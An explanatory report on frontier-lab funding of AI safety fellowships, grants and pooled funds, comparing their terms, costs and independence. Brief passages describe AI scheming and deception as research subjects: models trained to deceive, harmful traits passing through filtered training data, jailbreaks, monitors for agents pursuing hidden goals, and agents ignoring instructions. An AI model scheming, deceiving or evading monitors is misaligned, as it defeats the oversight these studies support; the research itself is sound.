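# AI safety fellowships paid for by frontier labs: how they work, and whether they steady the training of researchers or make it dependent

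## How AI safety training is paid for, and the forms lab money takes

AI safety researchers study how to prevent harmful outcomes from AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. The field's best-known problem is alignment, which means designing a system to follow its users' intentions and behave well. Researchers run experiments on AI models, try to work out what goes on inside them, and build tests for dangerous abilities. They need salaries, office space and compute (the processing power for experiments, or the money to buy it). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of the field's donors last updated in January 2025, treats funding as a prerequisite for nearly all such work, whether it is done at a company, at a university or at home.

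Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They employ some of these researchers and now also help pay to train people who do not work for them. That money may make a young field more stable, but it may also leave new researchers dependent on the companies whose models they are learning to examine.

### What a fellowship provides and what it costs

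A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research placement with a mentor, usually lasting three to six months. According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), mentored programmes like these are the most common way into a research role from outside the field. MATS, based in Berkeley and London, is the largest independent programme, meaning one run by a nonprofit that no lab owns or directs. It had about 446 alumni when its co-director Ryan Kidd appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

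MATS fellows work full time for 12 weeks. Each gets a mentor, a desk among other fellows, meals, housing or money for it, a living stipend of $1,250 a week, and $2,000 of compute a week. The stipend and compute alone come to $39,000 per fellow. For other programs, Larkin lists £15,000 for 13 weeks at LASR Labs in London, and $8,400 a month for five months on the Astra Fellowship, which the Berkeley nonprofit Constellation runs. The desk matters more than it may seem because MATS says its fellows spend far more time with one another than with their mentors.

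Fellows pay nothing for the programme. Tuition fees would put off the people it wants, many of whom are deciding whether to leave a career for an uncertain one. It also has little else to sell, since its fellows publish their results openly. Donors therefore have to cover the cost, mostly before a cohort starts. On *MATS Funding*, a public fundraising page on Manifund, MATS put that cost at about $35,000 per fellow around 2023, not counting staff time.

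### The donors before the labs, and the loss of one

Until late 2023, a handful of philanthropists supplied most of the money for this work outside companies and universities. The biggest was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *overview* puts its AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor was the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund spent perhaps $4.3 million, but it filled a gap left by the other two by making small grants. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, enough to support one person for a few months.

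The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the wealth of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor for most of 2022. It launched in late February, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), and planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, across all its causes in its first year. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). The *overview* estimates that about $32 million had gone to AI safety by August. That is roughly seven-tenths of what Open Philanthropy gave the field in all of 2023.

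FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The team running its Future Fund had resigned the day before, and in a letter quoted by Fortune (2022) they regretted that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Grants already paid were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's creditors can reclaim payments it made shortly before it failed, and many grants from after 11 August had to be returned. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the drop in expected giving, for AI safety and other long-term causes together, at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

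By the following summer, the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money. Two of its staff, writing under their forum names, reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) that it wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, about $1 million a month plus overheads, but expected only $2.1 million. Part of the shortfall came from low donations, which they blamed on the FTX crash and a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies. The other part came from a change at Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022. It replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match of two dollars for every dollar the fund raised elsewhere, up to $3.5 million. Both organizations wanted more distance from each other, and the match gave the fund a reason to find its own donors. But until the match reached its ceiling, each dollar the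 fund failed to raise from the public also lost it two dollars from Open Philanthropy.

A shortage of this money can waste training that somebody has already paid for. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said that many recent MATS fellows had applied for grants to continue research they had begun on the programme, and that good applications were stuck. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows in that cohort reported fewer obstacles to a career after the programme than before it, but funding had become a bigger obstacle.

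The fund's own funding emergency was short. By mid-September 2023 it had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and its managers no longer considered it badly constrained for the next six months. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) reported on 21 December that donors had used up the match.

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which small teams try out a research project. It had run eight editions with 251 participants by December 2023, when its organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, explained in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that FTX money had paid for some of their earlier grants. After FTX collapsed, they froze $255,000 to cover claims from the bankruptcy. In June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 from the Survival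 and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends. In January 2024, with 130 people working on 26 projects, they warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they could run a minimal tenth edition if donations reached $28,000, but would run none without funding.

AI Safety Camp raised only enough for a cheaper edition. A normal edition cost $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends. The cheaper one cost $58,000, with $56,000 to pay two organisers for four months and $2,000 for software. It had no stipends for participants and no continuing help for the teams. Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* lists what the camp could do at different funding levels. With $15,000 it could support 10 projects but no full programme, with $40,000 it could run 25 projects, and with $70,000 it could pay a third organiser and run 35. Stipends needed $300,000. The page shows $45,115 raised.

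Losing a donor can harm a programme in two ways. If the remaining money can't cover the staff needed to run the programme, the cohort does not happen. If it can, the programme has to cut places and stipends. MATS, which is far larger and better funded, faced only the second problem. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) records that Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to MATS worth $2.64 million in total. MATS still expected less for summer 2024 than its ideal programme required, and was announcing mentors as it confirmed the money for them. An extra fellow then cost $24,400, so a gap of $1 million meant about 41 fewer fellows, at a programme whose latest cohort had 60.

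Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, had recommended against a grant because he was unexcited by almost all of that year's research directions and project leads. He gave this reason in a comment that others copied into the discussion of the 2024 appeal, and it makes the camp a less clear example of the effects of FTX's collapse. A former participant who now worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research disagreed about the camp's worth, credited it with starting their career, and had donated €5,000. The case also shows how few people a programme had to convince, since the organisers said the same evaluator had judged them for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

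Funding is much more plentiful now. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* mentions as part of the background that other grantmakers had moved into work the fund once did nearly alone. But funding is still concentrated. Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the 2025 giving in Manifund's table, though the table's figures are rough and count some money twice. Moskovitz has also become the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, contributing $29 million to its main 2026 round. A programme with grants from both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may therefore have fewer independent donors than its accounts suggest.

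### The four forms of lab money

Lab money means cash, compute or staff time that a frontier lab gives to train or support AI safety researchers. It comes in four forms, which differ in how much the lab decides.

| Form | Who chooses the people | Who chooses the topics |
|---|---|---|
| A fellowship the lab runs | The lab | The lab sets the range and its mentors propose projects; fellows choose among them |
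| A grant the lab awards | The lab | The lab names research areas; applicants propose projects within them |
| A contribution to a pooled fund | The body that runs the fund | The same body, through its calls for proposals |
| A gift in kind: API credits or compute | The programme that receives it | The programme, within what the gift can be used for |
| A gift in kind: mentors' time | Often the mentor | The mentor and the fellow together |

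The Anthropic Fellows Program is the main example of the first form. Anthropic asks for projects "aligned with our research priorities", and its researchers pitch ideas for fellows to choose from. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program announced in December 2023, are an example of the second. OpenAI named research directions it wanted, such as interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), and invited academics, students, nonprofits and individuals to apply.

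A pooled fund takes contributions from several donors, and one body awards the grants. Selection can be at arm's length, meaning the donors have no part in choosing who or what gets the money, but this depends on who runs the fund. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million, under the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum itself has managed the fund since then. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one round gave over $5 million to 11 grantees after calls on topics such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, so applicants had to propose work that fit a call.

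Pooling also makes lab money hard to measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contribute alongside charitable foundations, but nobody has published how much each gave. The nonprofit FAR.AI named the AI Safety Fund, Coefficient Giving and others as principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), so its budget combines philanthropic and lab money.

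Gifts in kind can influence a programme's research and admissions, though they seem the most innocent form of lab support. API credits are prepaid use of a lab's models over the internet. A programme can give them to anyone it chooses, but they can be spent only on the donor's models. Labs can also contribute their employees' time as mentors. MATS lets mentors select their own fellows, on the reasonable ground that they know best whom they can supervise, and its mentors have included researchers now at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab employee can thus decide who enters an independent programme and help decide what that person studies, even if the lab gives the programme no cash.

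Lab money in this sense excludes gifts that a lab's founders and employees make from their own shares, though those gifts also depend on the companies doing well. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a borderline case. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. At least one funder, the Astralis Foundation, refuses money from both major AI companies and their employees.

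### Two hypotheses

Under the steadying hypothesis, lab money gives training programmes a second, growing source of funding, so a programme that loses a philanthropist has another place to seek support. Under the dependence hypothesis, it replaces reliance on a few philanthropists with reliance on the companies that the researchers study. Growth in total funding is consistent with both hypotheses, so it can't by itself show which is right.

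Evidence for the steadying hypothesis would include labs renewing their support over years, and the programmes they support keeping their cohorts at full size when another donor leaves. Philanthropists would also have to keep giving as much as before. Linch and calebp explain that under the old fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the Long-Term Future Fund a dollar less. If lab money has the same effect, it changes who funds a programme without making its funding more secure. One-off schemes and funds that dwindle are evidence against the hypothesis. The AI Safety Fund, for example, named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

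Strong evidence for the dependence hypothesis would be a programme that could not replace its lab donor and changed its behaviour to keep it, by moving towards the lab's preferred topics or going quiet about the lab's conduct. Philanthropists have preferences too, so lab money has to be compared with philanthropic money as it really is. In the discussion under the camp's funding case, Ellen wrote of hearing that another training organisation had picked research topics to suit Open Philanthropy's staff. This is hearsay from someone who had publicly criticised the foundation. But the Long-Term Future Fund's managers also said that one reason for the fund to exist was to let small projects disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their next grant.

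Lab money could both steady a training programme and make it dependent. A lab that paid reliably for ten years would steady a programme, which might by then be unable to run without it. The two hypotheses differ most clearly in what they predict if AI companies lose value. If lab money steadies training, lab support will hold up or other donors will fill in, whereas if it creates dependence, the support will shrink and nothing will replace it. Philanthropy may be little help in that case. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argued in September 2026 that the next wave of donations will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fall in those shares would cut the budget for outside scrutiny just as the case for it grew stronger.

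## Reading the terms of the fellowships that labs run

A fellowship gives the lab the most control of the four forms of lab money. Its terms are easier to examine than those of a grant or a pooled fund, because a lab that wants applicants has to tell them roughly what it pays and what it expects. Anthropic has recruited fellows since December 2024 and has revised its offer several times.

### Getting into Anthropic's programme

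Anthropic advertises the safety places on its Fellows Program, but people apply through the portal of Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the Astra Fellowship. Constellation also manages the interviews. Applicants give references, take technical tests, sit interviews and finish with a discussion of research. They must be fluent in the programming language Python and free to work full time for four months. They do not need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and Anthropic says people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well.

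Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows. They must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, or get it for themselves, and they must live in that country during the programme. This excludes many people regardless of their ability. MATS sponsors visas where necessary, according to Larkin, and Constellation offers Astra fellows help with the visa process.

Anthropic has also changed whom it is looking for. In the pilot, it wanted people who were keen to do safety research full time, "including after the Fellowship", and aimed mainly at mid-career professionals changing field. By 2026 it also wanted applicants to be interested in working full time at Anthropic, as over 35% of past fellows have gone on to do. The newer wording makes the fellowship look more like a long job interview, though Anthropic guarantees nobody an offer.

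### Four months with a mentor

Each fellow picks one of the ideas that Anthropic's researchers pitch, then shapes it with the mentor who proposed it. In the pilot, Anthropic scheduled this matching for March 2025, after it had made its offers, so the first fellows accepted a place before they knew what they would work on or with whom.

The research areas have changed little since the pilot, apart from the addition of security. Fellows can work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that may know more than its supervisors. They can study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to watch how it develops. They can also work on interpretability, defences against attack, or whether AI systems have welfare that people should take into account.

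Fellows work 40 hours a week. They can use shared offices in Berkeley or London, where mentors visit them, or work remotely. In the pilot, Anthropic also promised weekly research meetings, a shared Slack channel and regular visits to its own offices, but said that fellows would not officially be its employees.

Pilot fellows had no privileged access to Anthropic's models. All their projects were to use open-source models, which anyone can download, or public APIs, which any paying customer can use. A fellow could therefore send text to Claude, Anthropic's model, and read its replies, but could not inspect its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. To study a model's internals, fellows had to use an open-source one. In its 2026 postings, Anthropic says that fellows will "primarily" use such outside resources, which leaves room for exceptions.

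A fellow whose project needs only public tools depends on the lab mainly for the mentor. The lab also supplies the stipend and the compute, but these are not hard to find elsewhere, and a university or an independent programme could host the project for the same money.

Anthropic expects the fellowship to end with a public output, such as a paper submitted to a conference or journal. It expected more of the pilot, when it wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a research paper.

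### Growth since the pilot, and what a fellow costs

Anthropic planned a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who would start in mid-March 2025 and stay for six months. They would receive $2,100 a week and share a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month. Anthropic had not yet committed to a second cohort.

Anthropic was recruiting a second cohort by July 2025. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellowship Offers $2,100 Weekly Stipend and $15K Compute Budget* (2025), the stipend was still $2,100 a week, the research budget had risen by half, and there were about 32 places for that October. The stipend had risen to $3,850 a week by January 2026, and Anthropic began to run several four-month cohorts a year. By November 2026, Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since the program began. If the two 2025 cohorts filled as planned and were the only ones that year, they took fewer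 than 50 people in total, and more than 150 joined in 2026.

Even so, places were scarce. Larkin cites an estimate from a guide on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 3–10% at other selective full-time programmes. The estimate probably describes only the October 2025 round, which had 32 places (1.6% of 2,000), so the odds may be quite different now.

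A reader can calculate most of Anthropic's direct spending on each fellow from the advertised terms, counting a month as four and a third weeks.

| | Pilot terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $2,100 × 26 weeks = $54,600 | $3,850 × 17⅓ weeks = $66,700 |
| Compute and research costs | $10,000 × 6 months = $60,000 | $15,000 × 4 months = $60,000 |
| Total per fellow | about $115,000 | about $127,000 |
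| Total per fellow per month | about $19,000 | about $32,000 |

Anthropic now spends about a tenth more on each fellow than it did in the pilot, but fellows stay for two-thirds as long, so the monthly cost per fellow has risen by two-thirds.

These totals assume that every fellow spends the whole research budget, takes no extension and receives the American stipend, none of which will be true of every fellow. London fellows cost less, because the British stipend of £2,310 a week would equal $3,850 only at $1.67 to the pound, far above the exchange rates of 2025. It is also slightly unclear what the research budget covers. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, treats the $15,000 as covering all research expenses, whereas Anthropic's wording suggests that it pays for compute and that other expenses are extra.

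The sums leave out benefits, office space, administration, mentors' time and whatever Anthropic pays Constellation. A mentor on $500,000 a year who gave each fellow half a day a week would add about $17,000 to the cost of a four-month placement. But some of the compute money may cost Anthropic less than its face value, because whatever fellows spend on Claude's public API goes back to the company.

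At $115,000 to $127,000 each, the programme's 200 fellows since early 2025 would cost $23 million to $25 million in total, or $17 million to $19 million if they used only half their research budgets. Either way, Anthropic has committed about $20 million, most of it in 2026. That is around 2% of the $1 billion that Manifund expected Coefficient Giving to spend on AI safety this year, but it is a lot for training, because at MATS's rates it would pay for the stipends and compute of about 500 fellows.

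### What the fellows have produced

Anthropic says that more than 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. In March 2026 it told applicants that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By June it had narrowed that claim to "one of our earlier cohorts", and Rumage says the figure is for the first cohort.

This looks like a decline, but it may only reflect the time papers take to appear. Suppose exactly 200 people have been fellows and 130 of them have published. If four in five of those who finish still publish, the 130 would come from about 163 people, leaving 37 who are still at work or waiting for a paper to come out. A single recent cohort could include that many. The two figures may also count different things, since producing a paper is not quite the same as publishing work. Publication rates for each cohort would show whether the share has fallen,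 but Anthropic's programme page gives only the overall share.

The best-known projects are serious research. The fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans to study what they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student acquired the preference, although nothing in the data mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models had started as copies of the same base model. Developers often train new models on text that older ones have written, so this result means they can't count on removing a bad trait by deleting the passages that display it.

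Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with their mentors Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, released open-source software for tracing circuits, the chains of internal steps by which a model arrives at an answer. The software draws an attribution graph, a partial map of the features that contributed to a particular output. A feature is an internal pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. A researcher can guess from the map what a feature does, then turn it up or down and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Anyone can use the software on the models it supports, with or without a connection to Anthropic.

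Other projects have helped Anthropic more directly. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Given a handful of attacks, the method blocks the whole class they belong to. Anthropic describes this work as a key component of its safeguards under ASL-3, the protections it applies to models that it judges could give serious help to someone making weapons of mass destruction. In another project, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian built AI agents that searched for flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and, separately, discovered two previously unknown flaws. Outsiders can learn from both projects, but Anthropic had its own reasons to pay for them, because it sells AI models and has to defend them against misuse.

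### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, this was hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI (2026) calls the fellowship a pilot to support independent research and develop new talent. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, which is less than five months, although Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes it as six.

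OpenAI promises a monthly stipend and support for compute but gives the amounts only in its application form. According to Scholars World, a site that advertises scholarships, fellows get a stipend of $3,850 a week, up to $15,000 a month for compute, and visa support. If that is right, OpenAI pays the same as Anthropic, and a fellow who used the full compute allowance would cost it about $150,000. The match may not be a coincidence. OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation in Berkeley, and applicants send their questions to a Constellation address. Constellation also gives its own Astra fellows in empirical research about $15,000 a month for compute.

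OpenAI did not give the number of places in its announcement, so we can't calculate the programme's total cost from these figures. Ten fellows would cost about $1.5 million and 30 would cost about $4.5 million, not counting mentors' time and overheads.

OpenAI states that fellows get API credits and "other resources as appropriate", but no access to internal systems. They can test how OpenAI's models behave from outside, for example by measuring how often an agent ignores an instruction or complies with a malicious request. But they can't rely on seeing how the company trains its models or monitors its own agents. This matters for research on agent oversight, which OpenAI lists as a priority area, because some of the most useful evidence is inside the company.

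The other priority areas include ethics, robustness, privacy and the misuse of models to cause severe harm. OpenAI invites social scientists and specialists in privacy or human-computer interaction as well as computer scientists, so its call is broader than Anthropic's for safety fellows. OpenAI says that fellows will work closely with its mentors but does not say whether the fellow or the mentor proposes the project, so an applicant with a firm research idea would need to ask. Each fellow must produce a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

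OpenAI's applicants also faced a wait of up to 12 weeks. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised successful candidates an answer by 25 July, seven weeks before the start. Anyone with a job to leave or another offer to answer would have had to plan around those dates.

Google DeepMind contributes to training through other organisations' programmes. Larkin lists it, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as a source of advisers for the MATS Residency, which pays researchers to pursue their own long-term safety agendas for six months to two years.

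### Fellowships that go beyond safety research

Some Anthropic Fellows do not work on safety. In 2026 Anthropic opened the programme to more of its teams, and by June it had five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. In September, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) listed the last track as the Anthropic Institute Fellows, who focus on economics and policy.

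In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. An environment consists of the tasks and their scoring. Anthropic suggests that fellows on this track might build environments for safety-related tasks, but also ones "to improve Claude models at capabilities" in fields they know well. On the systems track, a fellow might simulate how a specialised AI chip handles its workload. These projects can help safety researchers, and some provide infrastructure for other fellows, but they can equally help Anthropic make a better product.

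In June 2026, Anthropic told applicants that Constellation supported the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supported those on "capabilities-focused projects". Both groups applied through the same portal at the time. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a later posting, for January 2027, in which the two technical tracks have their own application and a workspace in San Francisco, with no mention of Constellation. Pay and compute are the same as for safety fellows.

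Anthropic's total may therefore overstate its spending on safety training. The company does not break down its 200 fellows by track, but if a quarter of them worked on systems or reinforcement learning, the upper estimate of $25 million would fall to about $19 million.

The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship is even further from safety training. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a job posting for January to May 2027, is for people with a doctorate or similar experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Fellows use Claude on open problems in their field and use their expertise to build evaluations and reinforcement learning environments. For example, a philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and an economist modelling problems with known answers.

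The fellows mainly produce material for testing and training Claude, and Anthropic does not ask for a paper in the posting. Anthropic argues that models that reason well about questions whose answers can't be checked would be useful partners in many fields, including AI safety. That's plausible, and a model with poor judgement could do harm. But a philanthropist who wanted more independent safety researchers would have little reason to count these places towards that goal.

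The Anthropic Residency is for established people such as professors, company founders and senior engineers. Anthropic took applications until 22 November 2026 for placements of six weeks, three months or six months, paid at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Six weeks would pay about $40,000 to $58,000, and six months $175,000 to $250,000. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) gives a range of £265,000 to £375,000 a year for Britain. Residents need no background in machine learning, and Anthropic sets aside time for them to study it.

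Anthropic's residents, though senior, do not have a free choice of subject. Anthropic's researchers outline the problems, and the company matches these to each resident's interests. At the MATS Residency, by contrast, researchers bring their own agendas. Anthropic's residents also work with frontier models, and the company prefers them to work in its San Francisco offices. Jobmeerkat lists research teams in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning as well as safety and security, so Anthropic's Residency, too, may pay for work outside safety.

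Access to a lab's internal tools makes it harder for fellows to continue their work elsewhere. Conceptual reasoning fellows use Anthropic's internal evaluation tools and lose access to them when they leave, whereas a safety fellow who has used public tools can continue the project at a university or a nonprofit.

### What the public terms leave out

Before accepting one of these places, a researcher would want to know who owns the code and data, whether the lab reads papers before publication, and how long it can hold them back. Anthropic does not answer these questions in its postings for safety, reinforcement learning and conceptual reasoning fellows, and OpenAI does not answer them in its announcement. Both companies say they want public outputs or work useful to other researchers, and Anthropic's fellows do publish. But these statements don't cover what would happen if a result embarrassed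 the company. The answers may be in the contracts, which applicants should ask to see before they turn down another offer.

The gap probably matters most where fellows see internal tools or unreleased work, because the lab then has a legitimate reason to check drafts for confidential information, and that check could also delay an unwelcome finding. A fellow who has used only public models has less confidential information to disclose, and other researchers can repeat the work.

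The table lists the main terms of the four programmes. Anthropic's systems and reinforcement learning fellows get the same pay and compute as its safety fellows, and their placements are the same length.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program (safety) | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Anthropic Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Not Anthropic in the pilot; later postings do not name one | Not named in the announcement | An employer of record, a firm that formally employs staff on another company's behalf | Anthropic advertises fixed-term placements; check the contract for the legal employer |
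| Duration | Four months, with a possible extension | Just under five months | Four months, with a possible extension | Six weeks, three months or six months |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week, according to Scholars World | $100,000–$167,000 in total | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata |
| Compute | About $15,000 a month | Up to $15,000 a month, according to Scholars World | No budget stated | A dedicated budget of unstated size |
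| Model access | Mainly public APIs and open-source models | API credits; no internal systems | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools | Frontier models |
| Who sets the topic | Mentors pitch; fellows choose and shape | OpenAI names priority areas; who proposes the project is not stated | Anthropic matches a defined project to the fellow's background | Anthropic's researchers outline problems and the company matches them to residents |
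| Expected output | A public output, such as a paper submission | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | Evaluations and reinforcement learning environments | Research on a defined project; readiness for full-time AI research |

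## Tracing lab money to outside researchers and independent programmes

Fellows on a lab's own programme know who pays them, but lab money usually reaches outside researchers through intermediaries such as an industry body, a government institute or a university. At each step someone decides which subjects to fund, whose proposal to accept or which student to hire. That person often doesn't work for the lab, so anyone tracing the money has to identify who made each decision as well as who paid.

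### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In the most direct arrangement, the lab pays the researcher. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million for work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Graduate students could instead apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

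OpenAI named three main research directions. The first was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. People would be in the supervisor's position with a superhuman model, and researchers can imitate this today by having a small model train a larger one. The second was interpretability, where OpenAI suggested building a lie detector for AI. The third was scalable oversight, particularly using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. OpenAI also welcomed proposals on honesty, tests and testbeds, resistance to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer. Applicants could propose something else, but had to persuade OpenAI that it mattered.

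After the award, OpenAI required grantees only to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. It also hoped to pay compute money directly to students rather than through their universities, so that the students could decide how to use it. This would give a student unusual freedom from a supervisor or department, but the student would also have no university as an intermediary in a disagreement with OpenAI. Grantees could join a Slack workspace with OpenAI's researchers and attend office hours, which might be worth as much to a newcomer as the money.

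Some of the money was not OpenAI's. The company launched the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, and did not say how much each had contributed. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI handled the publicity and administration. This is weak evidence because the commenter gave no source. If the claim is right, OpenAI ran a $10 million programme with at most $5 million of its own money. A philanthropist who co-funds a lab's programme can increase the lab's influence over who enters the field, and counting the full $10 million as lab money overstates what OpenAI gave.

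Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's guidance for applicants says how many people applied or won, because both predate the awards. The budget would have covered at most 100 grants of the smallest advertised size, five of the largest, or 66 student fellowships.

### The AI Safety Fund after Meridian

The AI Safety Fund originally had an outside manager between the labs and the researchers. The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum paid into the fund, as did philanthropic donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum has published only the total, so the companies' share is unknown.

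The Frontier Model Forum, the donor companies' own industry body, now runs the fund, whose outside manager, the Meridian Institute, has closed. The Forum has also narrowed what the money is for, and says the remainder will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". That description leaves little for training programmes that need help with rent and salaries, or for researchers with open-ended questions.

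It is less clear how much the change has affected who wins grants. The Forum reports that the round of 11 grants drew over 100 proposals and had a "rigorous review process". It does not name the reviewers or say whether Meridian had picked the winners before it left, which a foundation considering adding money to the fund would want to know.

The 11 grants averaged at least $450,000. All went to organisations, of which four are universities and the rest are companies or nonprofits. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The monitors are "black box", meaning they rely on what can be seen from outside the model. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools.

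None of the 11 projects is a training programme. Junior researchers benefit only if the head of a project hires them, and the labs have little part in that choice. The University of Toronto professor who received a grant, for example, can take on a doctoral student whom nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has heard of. The money is therefore hard to trace to the people it trains, because a list of grantees does not show who learned to do research on each grant.

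The fund can also support people whose training someone else paid for. In an appeal for donations to MATS, Kidd quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who said Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Philanthropists paid for most of MATS's work, and labs then helped pay for some of Apollo's.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project keeps the labs further from the awards. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, and its funding rose to £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and other partners joined.

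The UK AI Security Institute gives a figure for only one donor, OpenAI. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the company's contribution at £5.6 million, about 21% of the total. The shares of Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are not public, so outsiders can tell only that lab money makes up at least a fifth of the pool.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the strength of the team and how far others could act on the results, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty won funding, about one in 13 of all applications and nearly three in five of those shortlisted, so the institute made most of the rejections at the first stage.

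OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the institute's selection process and only lets the fund support more vetted projects. This is believable because the institute had already set up its process and had a large pool of reviewed proposals when OpenAI announced the grant, so the company could not have written the call around its own interests. At the average award of £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects. Nobody can say which 12, so no researcher has reason to see OpenAI as the donor who could end their project.

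That protection is weaker for a fund that hopes to raise more money from the same donors. The institute's staff would know which companies might give again, even if no company ever asked for anything.

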